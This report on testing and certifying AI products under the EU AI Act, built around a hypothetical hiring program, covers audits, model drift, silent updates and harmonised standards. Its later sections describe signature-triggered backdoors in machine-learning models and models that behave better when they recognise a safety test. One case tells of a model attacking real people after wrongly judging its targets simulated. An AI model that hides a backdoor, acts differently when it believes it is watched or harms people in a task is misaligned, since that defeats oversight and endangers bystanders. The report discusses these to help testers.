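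Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, but an employer with a bad result also had good reason not to publish it. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to much more expensive lawsuits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found only 116 published audits from the law's first 16 months, and had great difficulty locating them.

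Most employers rent the tool from a software company, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the tool's training data and inner workings. The city's rules also forbid auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so if 9,000 of 10,000 applicants leave the race question blank, the racial comparison rests on the other 1,000, who may not be typical. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime.

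In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

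The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The responsible department has since received a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts that the department will enforce its rules in general more aggressively. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the changes at the department nor the study affects what an audit must contain or who chooses the auditor.

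The AI Act avoids one of these weaknesses by placing the main duties on the provider, who can give a tester far more access than an employer can. But it still has another, because providers are the first to judge whether their own systems are high-risk.

### The breast implant case

A fraud in the European medical device industry shows what a paid assessor can miss. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that went to several hundred thousand women worldwide, and it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, was PIP's notified body and assessed its quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not examine the implants or the business records, which might have shown that PIP bought far too little of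 the approved gel. French authorities discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when a notified body is liable to patients for its failures.

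Schmitt lost in the German courts. But in another PIP case in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A testing company can therefore be liable to people who never hired it, but the claim may take a decade and end differently in different countries. The risk of such a claim is a weak incentive compared with the risk that a client will take next year's business elsewhere.

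The EU tightened the rules more directly with its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, along with tests of product samples. For an AI product, the equivalent would be an unannounced test of the version customers use. The AI Act gives notified bodies access rights and sets independence rules for them, but these don't apply to a laboratory that a provider hires voluntarily.

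### Who should choose and pay the tester?

The main arguments for a private market are skill and speed. Firms that compete for work have a reason to develop better tests, and a provider can pick one that knows its kind of product. A state laboratory would have to recruit specialists in medical records, hiring and face recognition on public-sector salaries, and might keep a small company waiting for months. Competition can also reward rigour if customers learn which laboratories to trust. It did the opposite in Gujarat, because the factories were buying a document for the regulator and gained nothing from an accurate one. A company that wants to find faults before its customers do has more reason to choose a rigorous laboratory than one that only needs a report for its sales brochure.

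Recent proposals mostly keep the market and try to improve its quality. The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance relies on private firms, supported by professional standards and an £11 million innovation fund, and lists testers' lack of access to information as an obstacle. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Singapore began to accredit testing firms in October 2026. All three leave the choice of tester to the company. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a new American non-profit, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers, to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

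In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) distrust any auditor hired by the company being audited. Unlike ISO/IEC, they classify paid outside testers as second parties. They also warn of "audit washing", in which a friendly audit does little beyond improving a company's image. They want the EU to give researchers, journalists and civil-society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. These outsiders don't depend on the provider for income, but they usually study systems already in use and choose which ones to study, so they can't replace a test that every product needs before sale.

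An arrangement much like Gujarat's lies between the extremes. Providers would pay a standard fee into a pool, and an authority would pick a laboratory at random from those qualified for the product. Even with only three to draw from, the provider couldn't choose the most lenient. A second laboratory would repeat a fifth of the tests, which would add 20 per cent to the bill if each repeat cost as much as the original. Repeats should cost less, because the test cases and the right answers already exist. The authority would have to keep the specialists' fees high enough to cover the work, because otherwise they would have a reason to skip some of it.

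A provider and a laboratory can adopt part of this without a new law. They can agree on the whole fee in advance and make it payable whatever the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to accept upfront payment for a similar reason. The contract can also require the laboratory to publish both passed and failed tests, and allow the laboratory to send a random share of its cases to a competitor for checking. A refusal to sign is useful information for the laboratory, because a provider who wants the report mainly for advertising will probably reject these terms.

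## What a passed test cannot rule out

Even if the hiring company accepts those contract terms and the program passes an honest laboratory's test, the report describes the program only as it was in the month of the test, and covers only the errors the laboratory set out to count. An employer who reads it a year later needs to know what may have changed since, and what the laboratory could not have found.

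### Changes after the test

Suppose the program must judge at least 90 per cent of applications correctly. It is right about 94 per cent of applicants with conventional careers and 80 per cent of career changers. In the test, 20 per cent of applicants are career changers, so the overall accuracy is 91.2 per cent and the program passes. Then a big factory closes, and the share of career changers rises to 30 per cent. The overall accuracy falls to 89.8 per cent, below the requirement, although the program is unchanged and as accurate as before for each group.

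This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use. Schweighofer and colleagues don't consider every shift harmful. If the program had reached 90 per cent in both groups separately, no mix of the two could have brought its overall score below 90. Setting the requirement for each group therefore also protects against changes in the mix.

They also give a limit on the damage. If the right answer for each input stays the same, the error rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. In the example, this distance is ten percentage points, the amount by which the mix moved. The program's accuracy differs by 14 points between the groups, so this shift lowers its overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. It would lose the full ten points only if it were right about everyone with a conventional career and wrong about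 every career changer.

Many shifts in the input data are harder to describe. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet using the original procedure, the best models did worse on them than on the old images.

#### Monitoring the inputs

A drift monitor compares current inputs with those from the test. It doesn't need correct answers for comparison, so it can run automatically. If the company accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real change, the monitor needs about 110 applications to detect a rise in the share of career changers from 20 to 30 per cent. Recruiters would have to grade about 2,600 applications to detect the fall in accuracy directly.

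A change in the number of career changers can be detected this way only if someone thought to count them. For photographs and long texts, Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to condense each input into a shorter list of numbers. They then test whether the old and new values of each number could come from the same distribution, correcting for running many tests. Comparing averages alone is risky, because very different datasets can have the same mean and variance.

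A monitor that runs once a month at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. An alarm is therefore a reason to grade some current cases, to see whether any shift has done harm, before deciding whether to withdraw the program.

#### When the right answers change

The relation between inputs and right answers can also shift. Suppose hospitals begin to require nurses to hold a certificate that used to be optional. The CVs look the same as last year's, but some applicants who were qualified no longer are. A monitor that checks only the CVs will not detect the change, and the limit on the damage doesn't apply, because it holds only if the right answer for a given CV stays the same.

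Only freshly graded cases can reveal such a change. The company should draw them from all applicants, because a sample of interviewed applicants leaves out everyone the program wrongly rejected. At five minutes each, a recruiter can grade 200 applications in about 17 hours, but a sample of that size will reliably reveal only a fall in accuracy of more than about five points.

Retraining the model on newer applications is the obvious fix, but the retrained model needs the whole test again, with the same precautions against repeated attempts. The old test result holds only for the unmodified model, and a neural network can lose old abilities while it learns new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The AI Act has its own rule for when retraining also requires a new conformity assessment.

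#### Silent updates of a licensed model

The hiring program can also change without its provider doing anything, because the licensed model may run on the supplier's servers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their models over the internet. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how a customer can stay on a fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one described in the company's safety reports. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024.

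Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary access, so they show what customers can check but not how often models change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They monitored 189 access points from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one piece of text in return. Some suppliers also report the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and test whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain. The test can detect a single step of further training, and running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only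 23 per cent of the access points they could reach through a large gateway reported the probabilities. The test also reacts to new hardware or software, and it can't show whether the rankings have got worse.

The hiring company therefore needs its own tests for updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies treat a new model version like any other software component and block it automatically until it meets fixed safety and performance standards. That works only if the supplier announces the update and keeps the old version running in the meantime. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and a set of new ones, and measuring the share of cases whose outcome has changed.

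Suppose the new version decides 30 of 1,000 old applications differently. If recruiters find that 15 decisions have improved and 15 have got worse, accuracy is unchanged. If six have improved and 24 have got worse, accuracy has fallen by 1.8 percentage points. A split this bad would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 updates, so regrading 30 applications is enough to detect a loss that would be hard to detect by comparing two separate samples. Comparing only the decisions misses cases where the program still rejects the same person but now gives a false reason. *RADE* therefore also calls for scoring the content of the answers.

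### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger known only to the attacker. If the trigger were a 64-bit code, a tester who tried a billion random codes would have about a one in 18 billion chance of hitting it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a backdoor, so that changing the last digits of the requested amount in a certain way gets any loan approved, and it secretly sells this service to applicants. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

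A firm can put a backdoor in any model by adding a mechanism that checks the input for a digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent an electronic document. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the same model without the mechanism. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has realistic computing power. It doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the model's parameters and might find the mechanism there.

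The other result does cover such a tester, but only for certain simple models whose training relies on randomly chosen features. The firm trains the model by the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then tell whether the model has a backdoor, even with access to all the parameters and the training data. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other common training methods, so their proof doesn't show that a backdoor in a modern language model could escape every inspection.

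The two results don't show how many products have such backdoors, but they do mean that a clean test report, however thorough, can't be the only reason to trust a model from an unknown supplier.

#### Removing or recovering the backdoor

The bank could try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Training the model a little further doesn't reliably help, because the signature mechanism can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs, as in randomised smoothing, can destroy a trigger that is a small change. A robustness certificate obtained this way is valid even for a model with a backdoor, because its proof holds for any model. But it rules out only triggers smaller than its radius, and an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a larger trigger.

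*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training data, a defender can reconstruct the rule behind the trigger. The defender needs the model's parameters and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. This works because if the model could learn the rule from those examples, the defender can train another model to learn it too. Before an attack, a laboratory usually has no examples of the trigger, so the result is more useful for cleaning up after an incident than for approving a product.

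#### Checks on the supply chain

Supply-chain checks provide another kind of evidence, about who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor. In the strictest version that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, the supplier proves mathematically that it carried out the agreed training correctly. The random numbers used in training must come from the customer or from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This method also works only if the customer specifies the training procedure in full, but most customers hire a supplier because they don't know how to train the model.

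The hiring company can still ask who trained the licensed model, where the data came from and who could change the files. If it receives a copy of the model, it can compare the file's hash with the one the supplier published. A match shows that nobody swapped the file on the way, but not that the supplier was honest. Permissions enforced outside the model limit the damage from a backdoor, as they do for prompt injection.

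### Models that recognise a test

An advanced language model may notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

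This matters for applications built on such models, especially agents that choose between actions. If the recruiting assistant oversteps its permissions less often when an inbox looks artificial, the test will make it seem safer than it is. The scratch detector classifies photographs and cannot recognise a test, although it may still do worse in the factory because the light is different there.

A model that thinks about being tested may not behave differently as a result, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference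 to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

By contrast, an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would behave well in real work.

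Anthropic's reviewers found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These figures don't show how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour, and the post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

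The main difficulty for a laboratory is that more test runs don't correct the error that arises when an agent behaves differently in tests it recognises. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 90 per cent of tests and never breaks the rule when it does. The measured rate will be 1 per cent, and a larger test will only give a more precise estimate of that wrong figure. Discarding the runs in which the agent suspected a test doesn't solve the problem. If it did so in 96 per cent of 300 runs, only 12 are left, and 12 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 22 per cent. The agent may also have suspected a test in those 12 runs without showing it.

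More realistic tests are the best remedy so far. AISI built a tool that simulates a programming agent's work inside an AI company, and found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often. A laboratory could test the recruiting assistant in a similar way, using a copy of a real inbox with invented names in place of the real ones. Afterwards, the company can compare the assistant's behaviour at work with its behaviour in the test, as OpenAI has begun to do.

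When a model may suspect that it is being tested, a bad result deserves more weight than a good one. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In repetitions of the scenario, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. A provider who dismisses a violation because the model knew it was being tested has to explain how the model will recognise real use.

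### Harms that the test doesn't measure

A program that works exactly as tested can also cause harm when customers misuse it. An employer might use the hiring program to choose which of its own staff to dismiss. The laboratory can test misuses that somebody has foreseen, but it can't draw a random sample of the ones customers will think of. Technical limits, such as accepting only files that arrive through a job advertisement, help more than testing.

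Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in this view because it wants evaluators like itself to have the same access as employees, but the point is easy to see in a recruiter's office.

Suppose the program wrongly rejects 40 of 1,000 qualified applicants. At first the recruiters read every rejected CV and reinstate 30 of the 40. A year later they trust the program, so they only skim the list and reinstate five. The number of qualified applicants who stay rejected has risen from 10 to 35, although the program's own error rate is still 4 per cent. The company can measure this over-reliance by mixing a few known errors into the recruiters' daily work and counting how many they catch. It has to repeat the check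 because attention fades with experience.

Interactions with other products are harder still to test. If ten employers use ten unrelated programs, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant, almost no qualified applicant will be rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same program for similar jobs, the same 5 per cent may be rejected every time. Testing the program at one employer would show the same error rate in both cases. A laboratory can test known combinations, such as the program with a popular tool for writing CVs, but only somebody with data from several employers could notice that the same people were being rejected repeatedly.

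#### Why rights resist pass marks

Effects on people's fundamental rights are the hardest of these harms to turn into a pass mark. A 5 per cent limit on wrong rejections applies to qualified applicants as a group, but an applicant rejected because of their age has a complaint even if the program treated the other 9,999 properly. Running the program also can't show whether an employer should rank people automatically at all, because that also depends on the purpose and on whether a less intrusive method would do.

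Numerical measures of fairness still require judgement. Some of them conflict, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave the choice between them, and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, to society and the legislature. A tester can show that one version of the program is both less fair and less accurate than another and should be dropped. But if one version is more accurate and the other has a smaller gap between men and women, the measurements don't determine which is better.

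A laboratory also can't confirm that the program rejects people for the right reasons. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, current methods for explaining a model's decisions can show that the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark, but can't establish that it uses the correct features.

But tests can measure some aspects of discrimination, and these are often the ones in dispute. Suppose the program wrongly rejects 60 of 1,000 qualified women and 40 of 1,000 qualified men. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, so it is probably not due to chance. This figure would greatly help a judge decide whether the program discriminates. Schweighofer and colleagues want the provider to record such findings in the technical documentation, which the AI Act requires to cover "potentially discriminatory impacts".

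This works well for detecting discrimination between groups that the tester can identify, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to know why an employer rejected them, or who objects to being scored by a program at all.

### Claims for the sales brochure

The left-hand column below lists hypothetical results of the kind a laboratory could honestly report. The right-hand column lists claims a sales department might be tempted to make from them.

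| What a test can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|
| With 95 per cent confidence, version 3.2 wrongly rejected at most 5 per cent of qualified applicants from the described domain in March | The program will do as well next year, or with other applicants |
| The mix of applicants has not changed noticeably since the test | The program is still as accurate as it was |
| The updated model decided 970 of 1,000 old applications as before | The update is harmless |
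| The model file is the one that the supplier published | The model has no backdoor |
| Two testers found no way to extract applicants' data in ten days | No such way exists |
| The assistant kept to its permissions in 300 simulated tasks | It will do so in real work |
| Recruiters caught 30 of 40 errors that the company had planted | Human review will catch the program's mistakes |
| The program wrongly rejected 6 per cent of qualified women and 4 per cent of qualified men | The program respects applicants' rights |

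## What standards, certificates and test reports count for in law

From December 2027, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the AI Act in a member state, can ask the hiring company to show that the program meets the Act's requirements, even if the company makes only claims from the left-hand column of that table and can prove every one. The authority will probably consider the laboratory's report, but no rule obliges it to accept the conclusions. If the company has followed a harmonised standard instead, the authority has to assume that the program meets the requirements the standard covers, even if no outsider has tested it.

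### How a standard gains legal effect

Harmonised standards are voluntary, and private organisations write them. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. By late 2026 only one of them had been through the whole procedure: EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems.

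| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard and names the legal requirements it should cover | May 2023, updated June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 write the text | Draft of October 2025 |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | From late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies approve or reject the final text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
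| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | July 2026 |
| Review and citation | The Commission checks the standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The date of the formal vote comes from a catalogue record of the CEN-CENELEC standard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, identifies the citation as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament also dates it to October.

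JTC 21 drafts the standards, and Commission officials attend its meetings and can point out where a draft departs from the Act. The Commission's request for standards covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission. Experts apply through their national standards body to join the drafting, and other groups can comment during the enquiry. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the network of national equality bodies. Representatives of job applicants therefore have some say in the standards, which they don't have when a provider sets its own thresholds.

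A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) lists nine questions for reviewing a standard. Officials check that the standard answers a request and that its drafters followed the rules. They then identify which clauses support which legal requirements, and assess whether those clauses satisfy the requirements given the state of the art. The Commission needs "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty". It can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with a notice that limits its effect.

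Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authority. The presumption extends only to requirements that the standard covers, so a company that follows a cited standard on logging gets no presumption that it meets the accuracy requirement. The authority can also rebut the presumption, for instance with a laboratory test showing that the program rejects a third of qualified applicants over 50. Article 82 of the Act also lets authorities demand changes to a system that complies with every requirement but still presents a risk.

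A company may ignore the standards and comply in another way. It must then describe its own solutions in the technical documentation and defend each one, perhaps differently to each national authority. For some systems, the choice also affects whether a notified body has to take part.

#### Shortcuts under time pressure

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures they adopted that October. A small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, CEN and CENELEC publish it without a formal vote and leave the enquiry comments for the next version.

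A standard could therefore gain legal effect with a fault that someone has already pointed out, and a provider who follows it would still benefit from the presumption of conformity. The alternative was to leave providers without standards even longer. Skipping the formal vote seems defensible if a second version comes quickly, but companies that have built their procedures around the first will have little reason to press for it. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

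The openness of this process is still disputed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more transparency in the drafting of the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In October the Commission had proposed changes to the whole standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Standards bodies also sell their standards, which limits who can read them. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

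### The standards still missing

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the main drafts as of July. On 21 October the European Parliament described all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still in development. "prEN" marks a draft, and the third column gives the main article each standard serves.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Status in late 2026 |
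|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12, 13, 14 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development |
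| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, which is later than the two organisations' own target of late 2026. The Commission then has to review the standard. EN 18286 took three months from publication to citation. At the same speed, the cybersecurity standard would gain legal effect in April 2027, a little over seven months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to the hiring program. That leaves a company little time to find out which of its controls fall short and then commission the tests.

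The drafts on risk management, data and accuracy matter most for functional testing. The computer vision draft will not help the hiring company, because its program reads text. The closest equivalent on the Luxembourg list is ISO/IEC 23282, which covers evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. An international committee is still writing it. CEN can adopt an international standard as a European one, but the Commission will cite it only if it fits the Act.

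### What EN 18286 says about a product

EN 18286, the standard presented in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, sets requirements for the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk AI system must have under Article 17 of the Act. The provider must set out in written policies and procedures, among other things, how it designs and checks its products, manages data, reports serious incidents and keeps records. It must also have procedures for testing before, during and after development, and decide how often to run the tests.

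Two hypothetical companies sell hiring programs and follow the same written procedures. Each sets an error limit, tests every new version, has a second engineer sign the result and logs customers' complaints. One company allows its program to wrongly reject up to 5 per cent of qualified applicants and tests it on 3,000 new applications. The other allows up to 25 per cent and tests on 40 old ones. An auditor checking whether staff follow the procedures will find orderly records at both companies. A good auditor may ask how the second company chose 25 per cent, but wouldn't learn from the records how its program treats new applicants.

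A product can be unsound even when its manufacturer's quality system has been assessed. For years, TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of the breast implant maker PIP while the company fraudulently filled implants with industrial silicone.

Good quality management is still useful for problems that a single test can't address. If the supplier of the licensed language model changes it, the existing test report is out of date, and the company needs someone who notices, repeats the tests and can stop the release. An outside laboratory can't do this. An employer choosing a product would ideally want both an adequate test result and evidence that the company will repeat the test when something changes.

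It is also unclear whether the citation of EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. The European Commission's updated request to CEN and CENELEC describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Every harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, and a provider who wants to rely on EN 18286 should compare that annex with the implementing decision and with Article 40, which creates the presumption. Even if the presumption covers Article 17, following a quality management standard doesn't create a presumption that the hiring program is accurate, robust or secure.

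### Should the standards contain thresholds?

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms objected in 2023, while the Act was still a draft, that the legislators and the CEN-CENELEC committees had both treated real guarantees of an AI system's performance as unrealistic. They argued that a conformity assessment without such guarantees would create false trust in products that nobody had properly assessed. The final Act requires providers to test against thresholds set in advance but sets no figures for them, so a provider can still produce complete documentation for a mediocre product.

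The usual reply is that no single figure could suit every use, which is also the reasoning behind the Fraunhofer catalogue. General standards can therefore only give providers a method for deriving a threshold from the risks. Where a use is narrow enough, a standard for that sector can set the threshold itself.

Such standards exist for other products. ISO 15197, which covers the meters people with diabetes use to check their blood sugar at home, requires at least 95 per cent of readings to fall within 15 per cent of the laboratory value, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre when blood sugar is low. This works because every meter measures the same thing for the same purpose, and a laboratory can determine the correct value. A committee writing a similar standard for hiring programs would first have to agree on who counts as qualified, and for which jobs.

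The reply is right about the figures, but most of what Nessler and his co-authors wanted doesn't depend on them. A general standard could require every provider, whatever the threshold, to

- describe the application domain and how to sample from it
- test on cases that the developers have not seen
- count a requirement as met only if the lower confidence bound exceeds it
- report every attempt, including the failed ones.

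Under the third of these rules, 94 correct answers out of 100 would not be enough to show 90 per cent accuracy, and authorities in Lisbon and Helsinki would reach the same verdict on the same data. The rule would work equally well for a tumour detector that must be 99 per cent accurate, but the provider would need many more cases.

Small providers would object to the cost, with some justification, because a test that satisfies these rules may need thousands of graded cases. A standard could let them use a smaller sample if they stated the weaker claim it supports. If the finished standards on risk management and accuracy contain rules of this kind, much of the 2023 objection will no longer apply. If they only require providers to choose suitable metrics and document the choice, the objection will still apply.

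### Other evidence, ranked by legal effect

Article 42 of the Act grants a presumption of conformity to some evidence other than harmonised standards, but it does not cover most of what testing and certification companies sell. The table ranks the evidence the hiring company might collect, from strongest to weakest legal effect.

| Evidence | Effect under the AI Act | What it tells an employer about the rankings |
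|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a cited harmonised standard | Presumption for the requirements it covers | Depends on the standard, and very little for EN 18286 |
| EU cybersecurity certificate | Presumption for the cybersecurity requirements it covers | Nothing |
| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act | Can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 | Nothing |
| Laboratory report | None of its own | Usually the most |
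| Private certificate for the product | None of its own | A good deal, if it rests on tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None of its own | Very little |

The last three have the same formal rank, so they are ordered by how useful they are as ordinary evidence. An employer who cares mainly about good rankings would order the table very differently.

#### Cybersecurity certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

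Under Article 42(2), a certificate from a scheme under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act gives a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as long as the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers. The first such scheme, EUCC, is for conventional products such as chips, smart cards and network equipment. If the hiring company stored its encryption keys on a certified chip, the certificate would be good evidence about the chip, but no evidence that the system could withstand poisoned training data or hidden instructions in CVs.

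Article 42(2) also accepts a statement of conformity that the provider issues itself, if the scheme allows this. EUCC doesn't, but a future scheme for less risky products might. The law would then give the provider's own statement more weight than an independent laboratory's report on the same controls. This makes some sense, because an EU scheme defines what the provider has to check, whereas two laboratories may test different things.

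In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added Article 42(3), which links the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act already contained a matching rule. It treats a high-risk AI system as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's procedures meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

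Under the last condition, a company must also address AI-specific attacks. Showing that it patches its servers promptly isn't enough, because Article 15 also requires protection against poisoned data and manipulated inputs where appropriate. The company still needs evidence from the kinds of security test described earlier. The link between the two laws mainly saves it from proving the same thing twice, and doesn't extend to accuracy or robustness.

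Not every AI product can use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products with digital elements. These include a program that an employer installs, but generally not a purely online service. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules start to apply to the hiring program. Its supporting standards are also at an early stage, and the first was published only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

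#### Voluntary certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and many companies advertise a certificate for it. Auditors assess the organisation, so the certificate is limited evidence about a product, as with EN 18286. It also doesn't give the legal advantage of a harmonised standard. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. A company with the certificate can reuse many of its procedures for documents, training and internal audits, but it should check each one against Article 17.

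A private product certificate, such as the one from TÜV AUSTRIA, may rest on a much better examination of the product, but it doesn't give a presumption of conformity or replace a notified body's assessment where the Act requires one. A provider who prints "AI Act certified" next to such a seal is misleading customers.

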